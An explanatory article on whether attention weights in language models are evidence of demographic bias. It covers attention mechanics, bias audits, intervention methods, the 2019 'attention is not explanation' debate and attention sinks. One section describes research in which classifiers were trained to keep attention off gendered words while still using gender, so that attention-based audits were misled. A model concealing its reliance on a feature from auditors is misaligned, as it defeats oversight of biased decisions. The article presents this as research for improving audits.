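# Attention patterns as evidence of bias in language models

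## Attention statistics, behavioural bias and the step between them

Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that set how much the model draws on each word of a text while it processes each other word. Researchers can colour the words of a sentence by their weights, and often treat the result as evidence of bias. They reason that a model favours a group if it gives that group's name more attention than another's. The text the model writes sometimes supports this conclusion and sometimes does not.

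In a typical study, *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024) gave four open models a short scene in which a grandson and a grandfather try to book a cab, then asked who was not comfortable using the phone. The scene doesn't settle the answer. The output probabilities showed which person each model favoured, in the sense of being more likely to name him, even though being named is unflattering here. The researchers then used attention weights to try to locate where in the model this preference arose, and counted layers that gave much attention to the favoured person as biased. They reasoned that attention weights are "measurable signals for how much importance the model assigns" to each person.

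The same reading of attention is common outside research on bias. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, remarked that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". A feature vector is the numbers that represent one piece of the input. After tests on text classifiers, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, disputed the underlying assumption that highly attended words are responsible for the output.

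Reading attention weights requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models with up to about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest systems now in use are much bigger. Tests of a model's output don't require this access, so they can also be run on those larger systems.

### From tokens to attention weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "grandfather" may become "grand" and "father". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It revises these vectors through a stack of layers, then uses the final vector at the last position to predict the next token. Most current models are transformers, a design introduced by Vaswani and colleagues, in which information passes from one token's vector to another's through attention.

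For each token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. The query of token i and the key of token j give a score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector, and the division keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The sum runs over every token that token i may draw on, which in a model that writes from left to right means token i itself and the tokens before it. Each aᵢⱼ is an attention weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights that one token gives out sum to 1. With only two tokens to draw on, a gap of 1.39 between their scores produces weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The last step mixes the value vectors in these proportions:

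zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Written for all tokens at once, this is the formula of the original paper, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Attention weights sum to 1, so a name's weight can fall either because its own score dropped or because the prompt gained a word with a high score.

An attention head carries out this whole calculation with its own matrices, and each layer runs many heads in parallel. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers of 12 heads. A prompt of thirty tokens gives each head 465 weights, so the model's 144 heads produce about 67,000 weights in a single run.

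Attention heads add their output to the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer contributes. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe heads as moving information from one token's stream to another's. They stress that the choice of which tokens to draw on is "completely separable" from what information the head takes and how it writes that information to the destination. The attention weight therefore shows which tokens a head draws on, but not what it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues also note that a token's stream often holds information about other tokens. When a head in a late layer attends to "grandfather", it may be retrieving information that an earlier layer moved there from "grandson", which comes before it in the scene.

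Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, sit between the attention steps. They transform each token's vector separately and add the result to the same stream, without using attention weights. The model gives each candidate next token a score, called its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the rescaling steps between layers are treated as fixed, each logit is a sum of one term for every head in every layer, one for every feed-forward layer and one for the original token vector. Attention weights directly enter only the head terms, where they are one factor in a product.

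### The statistics in common use

An attention statistic is any summary of attention weights. Researchers use one because 67,000 weights are too many to read individually, and their choice of summary strongly affects what they find.

Studies of how a model answers usually measure attention from the last token of the prompt, since the model computes its next token from that position. Adiga and colleagues measure the attention weight from that token to each person in the scene and average it over all heads in a layer. The average is convenient, but it doesn't show how the weight is distributed among the heads. With ten heads, it is 0.06 whether one head gives a name 0.60 and the rest give it nothing, or all ten give it 0.06.

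Another common statistic is the total attention weight on a group of tokens, such as all the words that mark a person's religion or sex. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models (2026)* used an "attention probing" method as a baseline, which works from the attention between the answer's tokens and such words. When the tokenizer splits a name into pieces, adding up the weight on every piece gives longer names more chances to collect weight. Adiga and colleagues count only the first piece when they measure attention, and alter all the pieces when they intervene.

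*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) corrects for prompt length by dividing the attention weight a word receives by the average weight over all preceding positions, so a value of 1 means the word receives an average share.

Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

Attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two tokens give an entropy of 0.50, an even split between two tokens gives 0.69, and an even split over n tokens gives ln n. Dangal and Shakya (2026) found in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that average entropy in OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, fell from 3.91 in an early layer to 0.79 near the end. These values correspond to even splits over about fifty tokens and about two tokens. Entropy measures only how concentrated attention is, so a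 low value can come from a sharp focus on a name or on a comma.

Dangal and Shakya also averaged attention over all heads and layers and plotted it against distance. In GPT-2, a token ten places back received 52% less attention than one five places back, and a token fifty places back received 90% less. Distance can therefore affect any comparison of two names in one prompt. In "a grandson and their grandfather", the word "grandfather" is closer to the question and could draw more attention for that reason alone. Some tokens also receive a large share of attention regardless of where the words of interest are, especially the first token of a text, which researchers call an attention sink.

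### Why the less attended token can decide

Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and one attention head at the last position attends to only two tokens, with a weight of 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Someone reading the attention map would say that the answer depends on the first token.

The effect on the answer also depends on what each token passes on. Following the formulas of Ferrando and colleagues, one can carry a token's value vector through the head's output matrix and read off how far it would push the logit of "yes" above the logit of "no" if the token had all the attention. Say the first token's push is +0.1 and the second's is −1.0. Each token's contribution is its weight times its push:

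| Token | Attention weight | Push on "yes minus no" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.08 |
| Second | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | −0.12 |

The head pushes the output towards "no" because the token that gets less attention has the larger effect. With these values, the head would push towards "yes" only if the first token got more than 91% of the attention.

If the two pushes were equal, the contributions would stand in the same ratio as the weights, and the attention map would give the right ranking. The pushes may be nearly equal for two first names of similar length and frequency in the same slot of the same sentence. They probably differ for "grandson" and "grandfather", since a model that has picked up a stereotype about age is likely to hold it in what the two words pass on. Ferrando and colleagues point out that, in general, attention weights alone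 leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. Weights are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a push is positive or negative.

Even the contribution measures only this head's direct effect on the answer. Later heads and feed-forward layers take the head's output as input and may amplify or cancel it.

### Behavioural bias and how to measure it

A model has a behavioural bias if its outputs differ consistently when only a feature that should not matter changes. This definition refers only to outputs, not to attention weights. To measure the bias, researchers build pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, a pronoun or the order of the options, and compare the answers within each pair.

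A single pair of résumés, one male and one female, is almost no evidence of bias. If a model estimates salaries for male and female versions of four résumés, the male version might get $2,000, $1,500 and $600 more on three of them and $500 less on the other. The mean gap is $900, but its standard error is about $550, so chance could easily have produced it. With the same scatter over 2,500 résumés, the standard error would be about $22, and chance could not plausibly explain a $900 gap.

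In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, keeping work history, education and skills identical, and asked five models for salary estimates and job recommendations. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gave salary estimates that averaged $899 higher for the male versions, though the difference could run in either direction for individual résumés. Across all five models and both recruiter roles they played, the male advantage ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%.

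Their design also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The male and female versions differed in adjectives as well as in name, title and pronouns, so the woman might be "understanding" where the man was "technical". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same adjectives, on 300 résumés, some models still produced a higher estimate for the man. Where they could detect this remaining difference, it made up between a third and three fifths of the original gap. The adjectives accounted for the rest, which makes them a confound if the question is about names.

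*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models rank the urgency of emergency patients, separates such cues by design. In one condition, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". In another, Keisha becomes Aaliyah, a name from the same pool of Black women's names, with nothing else changed. The second swap is a useful baseline for how much the answers vary when the name changes but the group does not.

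The order of options needs the same care. Suppose a model choosing between candidates A and B picks A in 80 of 100 prompts when A is listed first, and picks B in 70 of 100 when B is listed first. A tester who always listed A first would report an 80% preference for A. Across both orders, the model picks A only 55% of the time but picks the first-listed candidate 75% of the time, so most of the apparent bias toward A comes from its position in the list.

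Real models can be more lopsided than that. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked small open models which of two first names, listed in random order, better fitted a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first-listed name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. The odds of choosing the first-listed name were only 1.3 to 2.2 times as high when a typically male name was second as when it was first.

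Larger and newer models showed no statistically significant demographic bias in at least one careful audit. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups survived correction for multiple testing. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted artificial disparities in the data as a positive control. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish the smallest planted gaps from zero, so they could have missed a small bias. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

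They also found that the groups in one side test had different applications, a mistake that pairing is meant to prevent. The raw gap of 0.32 shrank to 0.01 when they held the application fixed.

The word "stable" in the definition rules out some measures that look suitable. Adiga and colleagues use a bias ratio, the probability of the more likely person divided by the probability of the other. A model that favours the grandfather three to one on one prompt and the grandson three to one on the next scores 3 both times. The ratio measures the strength of the preference on each prompt but not its direction, so an average of such ratios can be high even if the model doesn't consistently favour either group.

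### Four claims of rising strength

"The model attends more to this group" can mean several different things. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models' internals using Judea Pearl's scheme, which separates observed associations, effects of interventions, and statements about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence of one kind is not enough to support a stronger kind of claim. For attention and bias, it is useful to divide the associations into two kinds and to treat separately the claim about a general tendency, which is usually the one people care about.

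| Claim | In the grandfather case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The last token gives "grandfather" more attention than "grandson" | The weights, with the prompts, heads and layers stated |
| Prediction | Where that gap in attention is larger, the model names the grandfather more often | Weights and outputs for the same prompts, then a check on new prompts |
| Causation | Lowering the attention to "grandfather" makes the model name him less often | An intervention on the weights, compared with a matched random control |
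| Explanation | The model tends to pick older people for such questions because of this attention | A measured behavioural bias that shrinks under the intervention, over varied prompts |

A description of attention patterns is hard to get wrong as long as it only describes. The main risk is that writers can easily add "because of the name", which is a causal claim and requires a test that swaps names and positions.

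Testing whether attention predicts behaviour requires looking at outputs as well, and the results so far are mixed. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* the words that distorted a model's answers drew 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, while other words stayed below 0.75. Yet suppressing the most attended words regardless of their effect worked poorly. Many of them were harmless, and identifying the distorting ones required a test that left words out one at a time. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer failure. Of five kinds of text inserted into a prompt, a scrambled one drew the most attention but did not change the model's behaviour, and the only text that did change it drew less. Attention in that study tracked how unusual the words were. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large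 Language Models* treats attention to demographic words as one possible signal of biased answers, but cautions that it does not establish how the information affects the choice of answer.

Causal claims need an intervention, and researchers mostly use three kinds. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a head's output to zero or to its average over many prompts, to see how the answer changes. Activation patching copies internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, one could take a head's output from the run on the résumé of "Mr. Ryan Allen", insert it into the run on "Mrs. Emily Walker", and see whether the salary estimate moves toward his. Attention rescaling raises or lowers chosen attention weights during a run without changing the prompt. Adiga and colleagues multiply the weights on the likelier person by a factor λ between 0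 and 1. In the two-token example, multiplying the second token's weight by any λ below 0.4 would change the head's output from "no" to "yes".

Only rescaling tests the attention weights themselves. Ablating a head removes both its weights and its values, so a large effect shows that the head matters, but not whether its attention pattern does. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) gives a clean example of the head-level test. Ablating eight selected heads lowered a model's accuracy at judging which of two answers had more reports supporting it by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating eight random heads from the same layers, as a matched control, lowered it by 0.8 points. Without this control, the larger drop could simply reflect the general damage from removing heads.

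Dangal and Shakya tested the effect of attention weights directly by adding a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, which raised attention to those tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with one billion parameters, and seemed to get worse in a Llama model with three billion. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled. They conclude that such words affect predictions through what their vectors contain, and that the average attention the words receive is largely descriptive. However, the test has a gap, because they confirmed the rise in attention at a distance of five tokens but looked for the effect on predictions at forty to ninety.

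Explaining bias requires still more evidence, because an intervention can change a model's answers without changing the difference between groups. Lowering attention to every name, for example, might make a model vaguer about everyone. The gap within matched pairs has to shrink on prompts that researchers did not use to choose the heads or the scaling factor. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful patch shows one way to change a behaviour, and that other components may be able to produce the same behaviour without the patched one. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence, which they attributed more to loose vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

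Variety in prompts also matters because a prompt can indicate a person's group in many ways. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Tonneau et al., 2026) compared different cues for the same groups over 14.8 million prompts. The cues' effects on the models' responses overlapped only partly, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. An attention head that accounts for a gap between first names may have little to do with the gap that appears when something else in the text indicates the same group.

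## Text classifiers: changed attention, unchanged predictions

The dispute over reading attention weights as explanations grew rapidly in 2019 and was mostly about text classifiers, models that read a passage and choose a label for it, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs that researchers ran over the text in both directions. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary, so the vector it keeps for each word (the word's hidden state) also holds information about the words around it.

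Such a classifier has a single attention step, and it comes right before the output. The model gives each hidden state hᵢ an attention weight aᵢ, adds up the weighted states and passes the total through a linear layer with learned parameters w and b. Because the weights sum to 1, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, could write the logit for a two-way choice as

logit = Σᵢ aᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)

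Each term is an attention weight times a push, as in the earlier example of a head with two tokens. But these classifiers have only one set of attention weights, and no later layer can amplify or cancel the result. If attention weights explain outputs in any model, they should do so here.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A plausible explanation only has to convince a human reader. For example, highlighting "waste" in a review that calls a film a waste of time is plausible whether or not the model used that word to make its prediction.

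Jain and Wallace tested attention weights for faithfulness, requiring that they agree with other measures of a word's importance and that different weights lead to a different prediction. They trained LSTM models on film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news stories, newsgroup posts and hospital discharge notes, and on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

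To check whether attention agrees with other measures of a word's importance, they calculated how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word (its gradient) and how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means the two ordered a little over two thirds of word pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the average was only about 0.1. On almost every dataset, gradients and deletion agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

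Agreement rose sharply when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. The change raised τ to about 0.65 on film reviews and to 0.81 on notes about anaemia. They suspected that the LSTM had lowered agreement, because its attention weights apply to hidden states that mix information from many words, while a heatmap displays those weights over single words.

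They then changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. They shuffled the weights among the words a hundred times. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals without moving the output by more than 0.01. They measured the difference between the original and new weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap.

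In one negative review, the trained model attended mostly to "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 1 is positive. With nearly all the attention on "was" instead, the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed the score by 0.006. Across the datasets, Jain and Wallace often found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible but barely changed the prediction. The main exception was a task of detecting diabetes in hospital notes. Notes that did indicate diabetes contained a few telltale words, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

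Jain and Wallace concluded that a heatmap doesn't show that a model made a prediction because it attended to certain words. They acknowledged that gradients aren't a gold standard either, and that irrelevant words in a long text add noise to τ. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the low agreement, since it should also have lowered agreement for the simple encoder.

### Removing the most attended items

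In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently used a more direct intervention. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their classifiers chose among five or ten labels for questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some classifiers attended to words, while others combined the words of each sentence and then attended to the sentences, usually ten or fewer per text.

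Removing the most attended item nearly always moved the output more than removing a random one, which supports using attention as a measure of importance. But in the models that attended to sentences, for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. Repetition accounts for part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith also removed items until the label changed. If attention ranks items by importance, removing the highest-ranked items first should change the label after few removals. This took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradients (here, how strongly the output responds to each attention weight) often took fewer still. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking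 did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith called attention a noisy predictor of importance, a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace's.

Chrysostomou and Aletras later ran a similar test with five encoders, including BERT, an early transformer from Google. Deleting the most attended word from the text itself changed the label in 8.4% of cases with one common attention formula and 5.4% with another. When they chose the word by its attention weight times its gradient, the label changed in 11.7% and 8.2% of cases.

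### The reply: attention weights are not free parameters

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but not the experiments with alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. For an average IMDB review, which has 179 tokens, the search could adjust 179 numbers to match a single output. Its success is unsurprising and doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights.

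Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the logic. Attention may offer one explanation among several, and finding a second doesn't make the first false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, using two-way classification tasks. The simplest was to train the same LSTM with attention fixed at equal weights for all words. On two news datasets this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On AG News, for example, it fell from 0.964 to 0.960. These datasets therefore can't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention did help the model somewhat on that task.

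They also retrained the model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. Attention stayed similar across seeds on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but varied a lot on notes that did not indicate diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for such notes are therefore less impressive.

For a fairer version of the adversarial experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each text its loss was

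loss = TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_old) − λ KL(a_new ‖ a_old)

TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. One set of parameters now had to produce the changed attention for every text.

Finally, they used the attention weights of both models to weight the words in a much simpler network that processes each word on its own. If the adversary's weights were as good at identifying which words matter, they should help the simple network as much. The table gives F1 scores, with λ = 0.001 for the adversary.

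| Dataset | Original LSTM | LSTM with equal weights | Adversary | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversary column partly supports Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, the adversary matched the original's score although its attention diverged by 0.615, close to the maximum. So a properly trained model can attend very differently and still predict just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this but show the earlier method made it look much easier than it is. On the diabetes notes, an adversary with a similar divergence scored more than 0.08 below the original.

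The last two columns are their best evidence for attention. The simple network did well with the original weights. It did badly with the adversary's weights, except on the anaemia notes. On SST, it did much worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, which gave 0.812. So ordinary training leads attention to words that are useful for the task. However, this test doesn't establish faithfulness, because a word can be useful to a second network without being the reason for the first network's prediction.

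Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants. Their results still allow attention to provide plausible explanations, but they advise caution to anyone who wants the one faithful account. Plausibility isn't enough for questions of bias, because someone checking a hiring model needs to know whether gender affected the outcome, and a convincing heatmap can be wrong about that.

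### Why the weights mattered so little

The formula for the logit may explain why predictions stayed the same despite such large changes in attention. If every hidden state in a text has a push of +2, for example, the logit is 2 however the model distributes its attention.

Tutek and Šnajder found that LSTM classifiers come close to this. They calculated the prediction that each hidden state would produce if it received all the attention. In AG News stories that the model classified correctly, the average hidden state alone gave the correct class a probability of 0.887, so even the hidden states of unimportant words mostly led to the same prediction. The LSTM had spread the information needed for the prediction across the hidden states before the attention step.

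Tutek and Šnajder then penalised the model when a hidden state moved far from its own word's vector. The average fell to 0.615, and shuffling the attention weights now lowered the F1 score by 14.6 points instead of 3.9. The penalty also lowered the score by about one point in normal use. Training can therefore make predictions depend more on attention, though Tutek and Šnajder don't claim that this is enough to make the weights a faithful explanation.

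Depth seemed to have the opposite effect. In a preliminary test on IMDB reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

### Whether attention gets the direction right

Attention weights are never below zero, so the words with the highest weights may count against the prediction, as "good service" might in a restaurant review that the model rates as negative.

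Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the feature with the largest weight and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. If confidence fell, the feature had supported the answer, and if it rose, the feature had counted against the answer, which they called a violation. Since removing a feature can create an unnatural input, they used three removal methods and averaged the results.

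In LSTMs and other relatively simple models, the feature with the most attention counted against the answer in 30.9% of cases, compared with 42.5% for random weights. In transformers the figure was 45.4%, hardly better than the 46.8% for random weights. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced these cases to 6.9% in the simpler models and 28.7% in transformers.

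The comparison between the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers only answered questions about images, while most of the other tests used text. But when Liu and colleagues added layers to the simpler models on two sets of reviews, violations generally became more frequent.

### Occupation classifiers that hid their use of gender

The case most closely related to bias began with *Bias in Bios*. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. They measured bias from the classifiers' outputs by subtracting the share of men labelled correctly in each occupation from the share of women labelled correctly.

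In De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent classifier, this gap had a correlation of 0.82 with the share of women in the occupation, so the classifier tended to recognise women better in jobs that many women hold. After they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", the correlation was still 0.74. They then used attention weights to look for the remaining words that stood in for gender.

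Their gap is not quite a behavioural bias as defined earlier, because it is calculated from biographies of different people, and men and women may describe the same job differently. Deleting the gendered words comes closer to measuring that bias, because it changes only those words.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, cite that study as an example of trusting attention to reveal which words drive a prediction. They used the same biographies to show how such trust can fail. They kept only surgeons and other physicians, and discarded nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a strong clue to the occupation. Then they trained classifiers with an extra penalty:

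penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention weight on gendered words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.72 when these words receive 51.4% of the attention and 0.013 when they receive 1.3%. It grows without limit as A approaches 1. For models with several heads, the penalty applies either to the average over heads or to the head with the most attention on gendered words.

They tried this on a simple model that attends directly to word vectors, on an LSTM and on BERT. The table compares ordinary training with training at λ = 1. The last column gives the accuracy of models that were never given the gendered words.

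| Model | Attention to gendered words | Accuracy | Accuracy without gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 51.4% → 1.3% | 96.3% → 96.2% | 93.8% |
| LSTM | 50.3% → below 0.01% | 96.4% → 96.7% | 93.3% |
| BERT, average over heads | 13.9% → below 0.001% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |
| BERT, highest head | 99.7% → below 0.001% | 97.2% → 97.4% | 95.0% |

The penalty removed almost all of the simplest model's attention to gendered words but lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Removing the words from the text would have lowered it by 2.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between these two drops, because the test set had 5,037 biographies, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.3 points. The penalised model must therefore still have been using gender.

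In a second task, Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female by their pronouns alone and trained models to predict the label. The simplest model was 66.8% accurate without the pronouns. With them, it was 100% accurate and placed 99.2% of its attention on them. When trained with the attention penalty, it placed 0.8% of its attention on the pronouns and was still 99.2% accurate.

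The method sometimes reduced accuracy. In a sentiment task where the forbidden words made up almost half the text, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, while BERT's hardly changed.

Pruthi and colleagues then asked three graduate students to review predictions from the LSTM occupation classifier, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. The students saw 50 examples from each of three models: the ordinary model, the penalised model and an adversary of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter trained. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the predictions from the other two.

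Three students also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary model scored 3.00, the penalised one 2.67 and the adversary 1.00. The adversary tended to put all its attention on one meaningless word, which looked odd. The penalised model still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", so its explanations were plausible but not faithful. The sample was tiny, though the students agreed almost perfectly.

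### How gender still reached the output

In the LSTM, information about gender had moved into the hidden states of neighbouring words before the attention step. Pruthi and colleagues confirmed this with the models that predicted gender from pronouns. After training, they set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The LSTM still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly. The accuracy of the simplest model, which can't pass information between words, fell to about 50%.

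The simplest model compensated in another way, by lengthening the vectors of the gendered words. When a word's attention weight falls from 51.4% to 1.3%, its vector must be about forty times as long to contribute as much as before.

In BERT, Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between gendered words and other words in every layer, so that only the special token BERT uses for its prediction could take information from both. Accuracy remained high, so the model must have some way around the penalty other than passing gender to neighbouring words. In tests on sequence tasks such as copying and reversing, models that differed only in their random seed learned different workarounds. Some attended one or two positions away from the relevant word, and others put all their attention on the first position.

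### The objection that these models were trained to mislead

The experiment shows that a model can use gender while barely attending to it, but not how often this happens without a penalty for attending to gendered words, which ordinary developers have no reason to add. In the ordinary versions of these classifiers, gendered words contributed to accuracy. They made up 6.5% of the text but drew about half of the attention in the two smaller models. Someone who had used attention to decide what to test would have picked the right words.

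The objection is weaker against the opposite inference, that a model with little attention on gendered words doesn't use gender. The LSTM's main workaround relied on spreading information across hidden states, which Tutek and Šnajder also found in LSTM classifiers that nobody had trained to deceive. An outside auditor also may not know how a developer trained a model, and a developer who faces an audit has a motive to keep attention on gendered words low. High attention to a gendered word is therefore a reason to test the outputs with that word changed, but the test is still worth running when attention is low.

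*Do Attention Patterns Predict Model Robustness?*, a project by the GitHub user finite-sample (2025), examined whether ordinary models with more suspicious attention also behave worse, using three ready-made sentiment classifiers. For sentences such as "This action movie was amazing", the project divided the attention on sentiment words by the attention on irrelevant genre words. It then tested the models on sentences that break the usual link between genre and sentiment.

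| Classifier | Attention ratio | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on altered sentences | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1.531 | 100% | 85% | 15 points |
| Twitter posts | 0.544 | 100% | 56% | 44 points |
| Other reviews | 0.462 | 43% | 37% | 6 points |

The project reports a correlation of 0.757 between poor attention patterns and poor robustness. With only three models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 45% of the time. The classifier with the lowest ratio also had the smallest drop in accuracy, but it scored only 43% on the standard sentences, so it had little accuracy to lose. Three models that differ in architecture and training data can't show whether attention predicts robustness.

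### What carries over to generative models

Today's generative models are far larger than these classifiers, and their many heads and feed-forward layers let information about gender bypass any one attention weight in more ways. The warning about low attention should therefore apply to them too, though the exact figures should not, because they depend on how a particular classifier combines information from different words.

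The residual stream keeps each token's original vector in the sum, but this doesn't necessarily limit the mixing, because a model may not rely on that vector. Tutek and Šnajder tried something comparable by attaching each word's own vector to its hidden state. This barely changed the effect of shuffling attention on IMDB reviews, but doubled the effect on newsgroup posts.

The tests also need changes. Serrano and Smith point out that a changed label is informative when there are five or ten labels, but that almost any intervention might change the next word when a model chooses from a whole vocabulary. For bias in generative models, such as the salary gaps that Keita and colleagues measured, a better outcome to test is the difference in output between matched prompts.

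*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a case in which a generative model's attention did not separate successes from failures. Researchers told the model not to use a certain word and measured its attention at the point where it either obeyed or failed. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 before failures and 0.012 before successes. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These averages cover all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

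## The first token: much attention, little content

In most language models, most attention heads give the first token of a text more weight than any other token. Experiments on open models suggest that this happens because softmax weights must sum to 1, and the first token receives the weight that a head does not need for other tokens. A large attention weight therefore does not necessarily mean that the model favours that token. The pattern still matters for research on bias, because any change in the first token's weight alters the weights on all other tokens.

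### Discovery and size

Xiao, Tian and colleagues discovered the pattern while trying to run models on very long texts, and reported it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory. Xiao and colleagues tested this on a book with Meta's Llama-2-13B, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they stored only the last 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose to 5,158. When they stored the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it was 5.40.

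To test whether the meaning of the opening words mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, so almost all of the benefit came from having some tokens in those positions.

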